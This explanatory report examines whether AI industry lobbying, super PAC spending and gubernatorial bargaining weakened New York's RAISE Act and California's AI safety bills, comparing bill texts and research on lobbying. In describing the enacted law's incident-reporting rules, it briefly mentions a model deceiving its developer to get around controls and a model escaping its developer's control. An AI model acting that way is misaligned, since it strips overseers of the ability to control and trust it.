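# Whether AI industry pressure can weaken the policies of AI safety advocates in government

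## Who makes AI safety policy and who presses on it

AI safety policy consists of laws and official rules meant to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI systems, such as help with building weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, or a model escaping its developer's control. In the United States, state legislatures have made most of this policy. The European Union has its AI Act, which applies in every member country. AI safety advocates are legislators, candidates or officials who have publicly committed themselves to binding rules against severe harm from advanced AI. They want to bind frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws usually define these companies by their revenue and the computing power they use.

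Many of these companies, along with their investors and political allies, want weaker rules or a single federal rule in place of state ones. They can lobby, spend on elections and sue, and allies in the federal government can withhold money from states or replace officials. The questions are whether this pressure can dilute a safety policy, so that it survives in name but does less than its sponsor intended, and whether sponsors can resist it. Both questions depend on attribution, which means showing that pressure, and not something else, caused a change. This is hard, since legislators constantly amend bills, sometimes because the critics are right.

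### What the advocates ask for

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and a Michigan bill, all from 2025, give a fair picture of the demands. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) compared the three bills as they stood that July. The California and New York bills have since become law in amended form.

The California, New York and Michigan bills would all have made large developers publish a safety plan explaining how they assess and reduce risks, secure their models and test them. Leading companies already published much of this voluntarily, so a legal duty would mainly have prevented them from stopping. The California and New York bills would also have required developers to report incidents such as the theft of a model to the state's attorney general, within fifteen days in California and seventy-two hours in New York. The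 California and Michigan bills would have barred retaliation against whistleblowers and required anonymous channels for reporting concerns inside the company. Only the Michigan bill would have required a yearly outside audit.

Only New York's bill would have blocked some releases. It would have barred a developer from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk of a disaster on the scale of a hundred casualties or $1 billion in damage. This was milder than it sounds because the developer itself would judge whether the risk was unreasonable, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

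Duties like these need penalties, usually civil fines that an attorney general seeks in court. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by making developers legally liable when their models caused or materially enabled "critical harms" and requiring them to build in a way to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Phillips-Robins and Singer attribute the 2025 bills' shift from liability to transparency partly to that fight. The advocates were already asking for less when bargaining over the newer bills began, so an assessment of dilution that starts in 2025 misses that change.

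Each bill also needs a threshold for which companies it covers. SB 53's threshold at that stage was based on computing power (more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training a model), while the New York and Michigan thresholds were based on training spending, starting at $100 million. Raising a threshold can exempt a company from all of a bill's duties, even if the duties themselves stay the same.

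### The path of a bill

A state bill starts with a sponsor, who files it in one chamber of the legislature. It then goes to committees, whose chairs can deny it a hearing or demand changes before granting one. Bills that cost the state money usually go to a fiscal committee as well. If the bill gets through, the chamber's leader, such as the speaker, decides whether and when members vote on it. The other chamber repeats the process, and both must pass the same text. Each of these people and bodies is a decision point, meaning they can stop or rewrite a policy before it takes effect. Because a sponsor has to get past all of them, an opponent may need to win over only one.

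The governor can then sign or veto the bill. Legislatures can override a veto with a large enough majority but rarely do. A California governor must accept or reject a policy bill as written, so bargaining with the governor's office happens before the final vote or over the following year's bill.

New York's process differs in a way that favors the governor. The state constitution gives the governor ten days to act on a bill, not counting Sundays, or thirty days once the legislature has adjourned. But that period starts only when the legislature sends the bill over, and by long-standing custom the legislature waits until the governor asks for it. MultiState gives the example of a ban on non-compete agreements that lawmakers passed in June 2023. Governor Kathy Hochul did not request the bill until December 22, and she vetoed it.

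She can also agree to sign a bill in exchange for chapter amendments, which are changes she negotiates with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor. She signs the original bill, and the legislature enacts the agreed changes the following year. No rule forces the legislature to do so, but it has not yet broken such an agreement. The changes range from technical corrections to new thresholds to serious weakening, and Hochul has sought them on roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any governor before her. These negotiations take place after the recorded votes on the original bill, when its supporters in the legislature have already claimed victory.

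A law's effect can still change after it is signed. Most laws of this kind take effect months or years later, and the legislature can postpone or amend them in the meantime. Some statutes leave details for an agency to write. The attorney general chooses which violations to pursue, companies can ask a court to strike the law down, and Congress can preempt it by passing a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject. In the summer of 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, but the idea has returned in other forms.

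A member of Congress has to get a bill through a similar process with more obstacles. Party leaders control the floor in both chambers, most bills need the votes of sixty of the hundred senators to end debate, and the president can veto a bill that passes. Introducing a bill is easy by comparison. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms.

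Appointed officials write rules, run tests or advise under authority they already have from a statute or an executive order. The person who appointed them can often dismiss them, and a new president can cancel an executive order in a day, so anyone who wants a different policy can lobby the appointer or the president instead of the official. Regulatory capture is a slower danger, in which a regulator or lawmaker comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

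The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposes laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each amend the proposal and then have to agree on one text, mostly in closed negotiations. Much of the substance comes afterward, in guidelines, technical standards and codes of practice. The Commission can also propose amending a law before its main duties apply.

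### The actors

MultiState expected the RAISE Act to cover five frontier developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. They do not form a bloc, as Anthropic has put money behind candidates who favor binding safety rules, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has funded the opposing side.

Venture capital firms have a stake in AI policy through the start-ups they own. The most active is Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen advises President Donald Trump. Trade groups such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and TechNet lobby for many companies at once, which lets a member oppose a bill without doing so publicly in its own name. The Trump White House has largely been the industry's ally. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that the administration voided Biden-era safety restrictions and moved to preempt state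 AI laws.

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills and won a seat in Congress in November 2026. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. All three are Democrats, but State Representative Sarah Lightner, who sponsored the Michigan bill, is a Republican. Advocacy groups supply the sponsors with arguments, polling and public support. Two that appear often are the Future of Life Institute and Encode, a youth-led organization. They are small by industry standards. *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025) reported that Encode's political committee in California had about $120,000 when Meta was ready to put tens of millions into each of two committees of its own.

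Meta's committees were super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PAC spending is a form of outside spending, which is election spending by groups other than the candidates' own campaigns. Corporations and wealthy individuals have relied on such groups since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010, often alongside "dark money" organizations, which do not disclose their donors.

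Two networks of super PACs and allied nonprofits oppose each other over AI. Leading the Future gets money from Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and Brockman and his wife Anna. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that its backers believe regulation entrenches large incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should preempt state laws. Public First supports candidates of both parties who favor binding rules on frontier developers. Its largest known backer is Anthropic, which gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies and executives gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated groups on both sides before the 2026 midterm elections. How much such money can influence a vote depends partly on salience, the amount of attention voters pay to an issue.

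### Lobbying, and how much of it is on record

Lobbying is the direct attempt to influence officials' decisions through argument, information, drafting and access. The political scientist Anthony Nownes, cited in the Congressional Research Service's *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20*, divides the information lobbyists provide into a proposal's prospects, its likely effects, and what it could do to the official's own career. The career information connects lobbying to campaign money. A legislator who learns that a vote may bring a well-funded opponent has learned something useful, even if nobody intended a threat.

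Federal law uses a narrower definition. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) from the Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid by a client, makes more than one contact with a covered federal official, and spends at least 20% of the time worked for that client on lobbying over any three months. A company with its own lobbyists need not register if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter, and an outside firm need not register for a client if its lobbying income from that client is $3,500 or less. Registrants report their spending every quarter.

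Nobody publishes an official total for AI lobbying spending. Watchdog groups and news organizations calculate their own totals from the filings, and they count different things. The main figures come from Bloomberg Government, Oprysko's follow-up *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (2026), Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) and, for the latest quarter, Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

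| Period | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Almost $130 million | Lobbying firms' income from clients for AI-related work (Bloomberg Government) |
| January to March 2026 | More than $53 million | Lobbying firms' AI-related income (Oprysko) |
| January to June 2026 | $41.8 million | All federal lobbying, on any subject, by 11 large technology companies and their main trade groups (Issue One) |
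| July to September 2026 | $5.9 million | All federal lobbying by Meta alone (Gold) |

The rows in the table cannot be added together, and even the top two are hard to compare. Oprysko reports a 36% rise from the first quarter of 2025, which implies that spending in that quarter was about $39 million. Yet the earlier analysis called $37.2 million, in the last quarter of 2025, a record. The method probably changed between the two analyses. Spending is clearly rising, though. POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

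Counting lobbyists avoids some of the problems with counting dollars. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, used mentions in lobbying filings to identify 3,570 people who lobbied on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Corporations and their trade groups were the clients in 82% of the lobbyist-client pairings.

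These totals leave out a good deal of lobbying. The Bloomberg Government figure for 2025 excludes companies' in-house lobbyists, which is a large gap. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft paid outside firms about $772,000 for AI work but spent nearly $2.4 million on lobbying overall. Consultants who advise a company without registering as its lobbyists disclose nothing, and campaigns that urge citizens to call their representatives are mostly unregulated. Keyword searches also miss filings about data centers that mention only "energy infrastructure."

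Federal lobbying filings cover only federal officials, so their most serious omission for AI safety rules is lobbying of state officials. New York keeps its own register. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reported that Anthropic first appeared there in July 2025, the month after the legislature passed the RAISE Act.

The totals also combine spending by groups with opposing goals. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, largely to defend copyright against AI companies. Many of the start-ups new to Washington want government contracts and have no particular view on safety law. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among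 its subjects. Spending figures don't show whether a company lobbied to strengthen safety standards or to weaken them.

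## What counts as dilution: New York's RAISE Act

A policy is diluted when it keeps its name but does less than its sponsor intended. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it that December in exchange for chapter amendments, which lawmakers enacted early in 2026. The act is a good case for testing the idea of dilution because the texts from before and after the amendments are public, and both sponsors have talked about the bargaining in between.

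The sponsors have also explained the bill's purpose, which determines what counts as dilution. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, published in October 2025, Bores said that AI companies had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and then released models without the right checks. He wanted a minimum standard that would hold even when a company needed to raise money or meet a profit target. The bill relied mainly on disclosure, and *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the June text, calls it "centrally a transparency bill." But the bill also set a standard for what a safety plan had to achieve, and it banned unsafe releases.

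### Changes that are not dilution

Many amendments don't weaken a bill's purpose. A drafting correction, for example, brings the wording closer to what the sponsor meant. The first version of the RAISE Act covered smaller models trained on the output of a frontier model, a technique called distillation, with no minimum training cost. A later revision excluded distilled models that cost $5 million or less to train, which exempted trivial projects but kept the same companies under the bill.

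In a fair compromise, the sponsor trades one provision for another that serves the bill's purpose about as well, or accepts a critic's valid objection. People will disagree about which compromises are fair, because that depends on how much they think each provision was worth.

Delay postpones a law's duties without changing them. In the meantime, the law prevents nothing, and opponents get another legislative session in which to amend it. Outright defeat is easier to recognize, as when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and left California with no such law. Losses are hardest to detect when no earlier text exists for comparison, because a legislator thought a fight was unwinnable and either never introduced the bill or introduced it without its strongest clause.

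### A test for blaming pressure

Even a clear case of dilution may have nothing to do with industry pressure. Attributing it to pressure requires a single dated text to compare later versions against. The wording must have changed in a way that reduces what the policy does, and someone must have asked for that change on the record before it was made. No other explanation, such as the governor's own opinion of the bill, should fit the facts better.

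The weakest part of most accusations of this kind is the claim that the change matches what the industry requested. An industry that makes twenty demands will see some of them met by chance, and a group that wanted a veto does not get what it asked for when the governor signs an amended bill. A perfect match can link a change to the people who wanted it, but the official may have either given in to a threat or found their argument convincing.

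### Choosing the baseline

The RAISE Act had three versions before it passed, and the earliest was in several ways the strictest. The March 2025 text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and protected employees who reported dangers. It set fines of up to 5% of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, rising to 15% for repeat violations.

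On May 12, eight trade groups and think tanks and one policy analyst wrote to the legislature's leaders to oppose the bill. In the letter, which the R Street Institute (2025) signed and published, they objected to the annual audits, to fines that grew with computing costs, and to holding developers responsible for other people's misuse of their models.

Within a month the sponsors had changed all of these. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, a legislative tracker page, dates the revisions to June 3 and June 9. The June 3 text from the New York State Senate replaced the percentage fines with flat maximums of $10 million and $30 million. The June 9 revision dropped the audits and the whistleblower protections, though the letter had not attacked the latter directly. It also attributed harm by an outsider to a developer only if the developer could have foreseen and prevented it.

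The new maximum fines were lower only for developers that had spent more than $200 million on training. At that amount, the old maximums of 5% and 15% of training costs equal the new ones of $10 million and $30 million. A developer just over the bill's $100 million threshold faced a higher maximum than before. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million.

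The requests match the changes here and the dates fit, but persuasion explains the changes about as well as pressure does. Bores told Transformer that he gave the leading companies a draft in autumn 2024 and another in December, and that some of them responded with "very substantive engagement." He and Gounardes may have changed the bill because they thought the critics were partly right, or because they needed the votes.

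The bill that passed on June 12 is a more defensible baseline for measuring dilution, because both chambers voted for it and Bores was still urging Hochul to sign it when she proposed her changes. But this baseline understates what the bill lost after March, since the audits and whistleblower protections were removed before it passed.

### From the June bill to the 2026 law

On December 9 Hochul sent lawmakers a "redline," a copy of the bill marked up with her changes. Two people who had read it told the journalist Lapowsky that Hochul had struck out the entire text and replaced it with nearly unchanged wording from California's SB 53 (*New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*). According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless lawmakers accepted this text.

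Hochul had more leverage than the bill's sponsors. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the bill would have died if she had done nothing by the end of the year. The sponsors were therefore choosing between a weaker law and, quite possibly, no law. They negotiated some provisions back in, and she signed the bill on December 19.

On January 8, the New York State Senate (2026) published the amendment that carried out the deal. It repeals the June text and replaces it with a new one under the same title. The Senate approved it 58 to 1, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, and Hochul signed it on March 27. Apart from the start date, its main terms match those reporters described in December, so the table below lists the deal and the amendment in one column. The terms of the governor's rewrite come from Lapowsky and from Dayen, the executive editor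 of *The American Prospect*.

| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Governor's rewrite, December 2025 | December deal, enacted in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Duty to report stolen model weights | When the theft shows an increased risk of critical harm | Only after harm | Only after harm |
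| Ban on releasing unsafe models | Yes | No | No |
| Main threshold | $100 million spent on training | $500 million in yearly revenue | $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Start date | 90 days after signing | Not reported | January 1, 2027 |

The maximum fines in the enacted law are a tenth of those in the June bill. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which the new law's main duties begin, the June maximums of $10 million and $30 million equal 2% and 6% of a year's revenue, while the enacted maximums of $1 million and $3 million equal 0.2% and 0.6%. The fines are a smaller share of revenue for larger companies. At $10 billion in revenue, a $30 million fine is 0.3% and a $3 million fine is 0.03%.

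The New York State Senate's June text let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop doing something or to correct it. The clause on violations in the enacted law provides only for fines. This deletion may matter as much as the lower fines, since the biggest developers could have afforded even the June amounts.

The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline from the governor's rewrite. In both the June bill and the enacted law, the 72 hours start when the developer learns of an incident or has good reason to believe that one has happened. But "incident" covers much less in the enacted law. The June bill defined a "safety incident" to include the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, unauthorized use, and autonomous behavior that no user had requested. The event didn't have to cause harm if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk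 of harm.

The enacted law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident." The term covers unauthorized access to the weights or loss of control over a model if death or bodily injury results, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true. Developers must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. Lapowsky and the San Francisco Public Press (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, both concluded that developers would have to report only after harm had occurred, which is nearly right but leaves out the deception provision.

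The new definition weakens the reporting duty most clearly when someone steals a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer. Under the June bill, a developer would have had 72 hours to report a theft that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if the thieves had not yet used the weights. Under the enacted law, the developer has no duty to report the theft until it leads to a death, an injury or a billion-dollar loss, when a warning is of little use. Gounardes's communications director told the Public Press that the original clause was meant to close a loophole in California's law.

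The final law also dropped the ban on unsafe releases and the requirement that a safety plan describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm. Large developers must now publish a detailed safety plan, follow it, and explain any material change to it. The law doesn't require a company to promise that it won't release a model that fails certain tests, but a company that makes this promise in its plan has to keep it, because the attorney general can fine a company for breaking its own plan.

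The revenue threshold leaves out companies that the June bill would have covered. A start-up can raise a lot of money and train a powerful model long before it has much revenue, and Transformer gave AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, as a likely example. The enacted law still requires such a company to publish a basic report on each new model and to report critical safety incidents. But the clause on fines mentions only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, so a smaller company would not face these fines for failing to meet those requirements.

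The rewrite also dropped the clause on distillation. The sponsors had included it with DeepSeek in mind, because the Chinese company had reportedly trained models on the output of other models. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that the rewrite "let China off the hook." That slightly exaggerates the change, because the June bill would have covered DeepSeek only if it had also spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

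The new text is broader in some places. It treats any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as a frontier model, whatever the training cost, so companies will not fall outside the law as computing gets cheaper. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, while the June bill set the threshold at a hundred. Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

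Besides diluting the law, the amendment delayed it. Under the June text, the law was due to take effect around March 19, 2026. Hochul signed the amendment about a week after that, so the stricter version seems to have been in force for a few days.

### The campaign against the bill

At first the opponents asked for a veto. CCIA (2025), a trade association of computer and communications companies, requested one five days after the bill passed, arguing that developers would be liable for uses they could not control. NetChoice's *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act* also argued that the bill would add to a patchwork of state rules and raise free-speech problems by forcing companies to publish information.

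The American Innovators Network, a group that Andreessen Horowitz backs, took the campaign to the public. Its web page, *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY*, asked visitors to tell Hochul to veto the bill. Transformer found in the group's state filings and advertising records that it had lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for 2025 and had spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against the RAISE Act. Google had displayed those advertisements more than six million times by early October. The group's Facebook advertisements cost roughly another $57,000 to $70,000, and some came with a form letter to the governor. Dayen reported that the group was also sending New Yorkers mass text messages.

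These are small sums for the industry, and they exclude the largest companies' own lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported in December that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their state lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act.

After California enacted SB 53 at the end of September, opponents of the RAISE Act could ask for something other than a veto. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies and start-ups had been urging major changes that would bring the bill closer to the California law. According to Dayen, a representative of Tech:NYC, the state's technology trade group, had recently told *The New York Times* the same thing. This request was much easier to grant than a veto because Hochul could agree to it and still sign an AI safety law. In October, Transformer's sources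 had thought SB 53 made a veto unlikely, but they worried that the bill would come out weaker.

Hochul was raising money for her 2026 reelection campaign throughout this period. The Public Press, drawing on the *Times*, reported that she traveled to San Francisco to collect donations with the help of Julie Samuels, president of Tech:NYC, and Ron Conway, an investor who had opposed the bill for months and was backing the super PAC Leading the Future. Supporters of the bill gave too, and on October 3 Bores co-hosted a fundraiser for her at a Manhattan restaurant that brought in nearly $250,000. Sources told Dayen that she had let the bill sit to get as much as possible from both camps. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have "no impact on government decisions."

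Leading the Future began advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress, in the same week as the redline. The primary was still months away, and Lapowsky suggested that the group may also have been targeting the governor. One anonymous source who had read the redline said, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." That is a guess, and the advertisements appeared so close to the redline that the governor's staff had probably already drafted much of it.

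Gounardes gave the fullest account from inside the negotiations. "We felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community," he told the Public Press. He said well-funded groups had paid for online advertisements and text messages claiming that the bill would ruin practically everything. He also confirmed that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach. His account is good evidence of what the governor demanded but weaker evidence of why she demanded it. He also has an interest in blaming the lobbyists, because he sponsored the bill and accepted a weaker law.

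Supporters pressed Hochul too. In a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group of parents asked her to sign the bill as passed. Some of them had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. Of the 79 letters that legislators received about the bill, 73 were in favor, according to the Public Press, and a poll found that 84% of New Yorkers supported it.

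### Other explanations

Hochul may simply have wanted New York's rules to match California's. There are reasonable arguments for this. The same few companies must comply with both states' laws, and if the states defined an incident differently, those companies would need two sets of procedures for a single event. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the outcome for these reasons.

But matching California was also what the industry had requested, so it is hard to treat as an alternative to the industry's influence. It also doesn't explain the final deal, in which Hochul accepted a shorter deadline than California's, a higher fine for repeat violations and a regulator with wider powers. If she could depart from California on those points, she could have done so on stolen weights. Some of the wording she copied had already resulted from lobbying. California's threshold started at $100 million, and legislators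 raised it to $500 million "to address opposition concerns," according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025).

The drafters also didn't need to write the new rule on stolen weights as they did. *The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill, defines a critical safety incident in almost the same words but counts unauthorized access to weights whether or not anyone is hurt. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, does not require actual harm either.

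A second possibility is that Hochul feared a federal challenge to the law. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11 and had announced it earlier that week, so she could have seen it coming when she sent the redline. Some people had also proposed SB 53 as a model for a national standard, which might have made a copy of it look safer. But a copy offered little protection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the New York and California laws could both be prime targets under the order. If Hochul was mainly worried about a federal lawsuit, she could also have vetoed the bill. Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025) describes her signature as "an ostensible act of defiance" toward Trump.

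Her own opinion of the bill is the hardest explanation to rule out. She wrote in her signing memo that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." Critics with no obvious stake in frontier models had said something similar. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that the phrase "unreasonable risk" left too much to the attorney general's discretion. That is a fair objection to the ban on releases, which relied on the phrase, but it doesn't apply to the fines, which were already specific, or to the revenue threshold. The rule on stolen weights was also specific, except for its test of whether a theft had increased the risk.

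The governor also went further than one of the main lobbying groups wanted. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had told lawmakers it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, and the redline did not reflect those preferences. Tech:NYC's lobbying therefore cannot explain the whole rewrite. Other companies may have asked for more, or her staff may have found it simplest to copy an existing law.

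The evidence that industry pressure mattered is strongest for the revenue threshold. The threshold helps companies with plenty of investment and few sales, which are the companies owned by the most active opponents, venture capital firms. After Hochul signed, the American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* thanked her for amendments that "recognize the unique needs of Little Tech," its term for start-ups. Pressure may also explain the change to the ban on releases, because the groups that wrote in May had attacked any rule that applied before a model came out, but the complaint about vague wording is a serious alternative explanation. The lower fines and the narrower duty to report stolen weights came with the California text, which the industry requested as a whole, and there is no public request for either change specifically.

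The start date does not meet the test for dilution. No public request for it has surfaced, and the state had to set up a new office and a reporting system before companies could comply.

The industry got a large part of what it requested, and the alternative explanations do not fully account for the result. It is not known whether the advertisements and fundraisers achieved this or whether the argument for one set of rules would have been enough. The industry also lost on several points. The trade groups did not get the veto they wanted. The law still uses computing power as a trigger for regulation, despite objections from the AI Alliance, which represents open-source developers. Berman and Oberfield report strong efforts to lengthen the reporting deadline to fifteen days, but these also failed.

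### What the sponsors kept

Gounardes and Bores presented the result as a victory. In the New York State Senate's press release on the day of the signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), they listed where New York's law went further than California's: the 72-hour deadline, reports based on a reasonable belief that an incident had happened, more detailed safety plans, higher fines for repeat violations, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers. They did not mention what they had given up. In City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Gounardes said New York now had "the strongest law in the country."

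The Public Press, by contrast, described the two states' laws as "nearly indistinguishable in their regulatory effect." One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing the governor's rewrite and vetoing the bill, though the source gave this view before the sponsors had won anything back.

Much of this disagreement is about which baseline to use. The sponsors compared the law with California's, and by that measure they gained something. But dilution has to be measured against the June bill. Compared with that bill, the final law dropped the ban on unsafe releases and most of the early warnings, and cut the fines by nine-tenths. It kept the duty to publish and follow a safety plan, which was a large part of what Bores had wanted.

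The Public Press probably undervalues the new office. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers note that the office can write any rules needed to carry out the act, a power California's law does not give its agency, and that the financial services department has been a leading regulator of cybersecurity for almost a decade. The act specifically allows the office to consider additional reporting requirements, so it might be able to make developers report stolen weights before anyone gets hurt, although a company could argue in court that the legislature had deliberately decided otherwise. The office reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints, so Governor Hochul, who insisted on the narrower definition, would have to at least tolerate such a rule. Gounardes told the Public Press that he could not bring Hochul's office around to his view of California's approach,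 and that he may come back to fix it.

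## Lobbying as argument and access: California's two AI safety bills

The California wording that Hochul insisted on came out of two years of lobbying in Sacramento. Newsom vetoed Senator Wiener's first AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and signed his second, SB 53, in September 2025. Companies put many of their objections to the first bill in letters that are now public, so readers can compare their requests with the changes Wiener made. Much less is on record about the second bill.

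### How lobbying works

One account treats lobbying as persuasion. Lobbyists know things that legislators don't, such as how a rule would work inside a company or how voters in a district would react to it, and they use this information to change legislators' minds. But lobbyists also have a reason to exaggerate, and legislators know this, which limits how far lobbyists can persuade them.

Another account treats lobbying as an exchange of donors' money for officials' votes or time. No court will enforce such a deal, so either side can break it. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) found the evidence for vote buying mixed at best. In one of the most careful studies it reviewed, farm groups appeared to win votes on the 1985 and 1990 farm bills with extra contributions of only $180 and $130. If contributions that small could buy votes, far more people would make them.

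Both accounts have trouble explaining why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbying is mainly a subsidy. Influencing a policy takes work, such as drafting text, counting votes and negotiating, and legislators have few staff, little time and many other issues to deal with. A lobbyist who supplies research, drafting and political intelligence lets a friendly legislator do more on the lobbyist's issue, so policy can change without anyone being persuaded. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to win over opponents or undecided members, but think this is relatively uncommon.

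The subsidy account makes it harder to tell whether industry pressure changed a bill. If a committee chair who already doubts a bill adopts amendments that a company drafted, the company has made the change easier, but the chair has not given in to pressure.

### What money buys

Donors often get to meet the officials they support, but this doesn't prove that money got them the meeting, since people tend to give to politicians who agree with them. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment that avoids this problem.

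In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked the offices of 191 House members, all from one party, to meet with some local CREDO members about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone due to attend had donated to political campaigns. Researchers sorted the offices into groups of three similar ones. In each group, CREDO told one office, picked at random, that the visitors were "local campaign donors" and told the other two that they were "local constituents." It did not tell any office which politicians the visitors had donated to.

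Offices granted meetings at similar rates, 51.6% for donors and 56.7% for constituents, but donors met more senior people. They got a member of Congress or a chief of staff in 12.5% of offices, compared with 2.4% for constituents, and a senior official of some kind in 18.8%, compared with 5.5%. The counts are small, since the 12.5% and 2.4% work out to eight offices out of 64 and three out of 127. Still, differences this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

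The experiment could not show whether better access changed policy. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal shares across the two groups, and Congress never voted on it.

Donors may also have no advantage when they want something other than a meeting. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how municipalities in five states, including California and New York, complied with freedom of information requests in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials*, and found no evidence that donors did better. The two results are compatible because the law requires a city to answer a records request, while senior officials can choose whom to meet.

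The best evidence on outcomes comes from Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They took a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington between 1999 and 2002, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed the issues for about four years. For each issue, they grouped everyone who wanted the same result into a "side" and compared the sides' resources. The side with more of a given resource, such as lobbying money or campaign contributions, won between 45% and 56% of the time, which is close to chance. Overall, Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

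They did not conclude that money is useless. Rich groups often worked alongside poor ones, which evened out the two sides' resources, and when one side mobilized, the other usually did too. Allies in the middle ranks of government, such as committee chairs, did help. One of the best predictors of success was defending the policy already in place.

That last finding favors AI companies in any state without a safety law, because the advocates are the ones seeking change. The study is less informative about dilution, because its main measure recorded whether a side got all, part or none of what it wanted, and a weakened law could count as a partial success for both sides. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) also argues that the two sides' total resources can cancel out while a small top tier of groups still tends to get its way.

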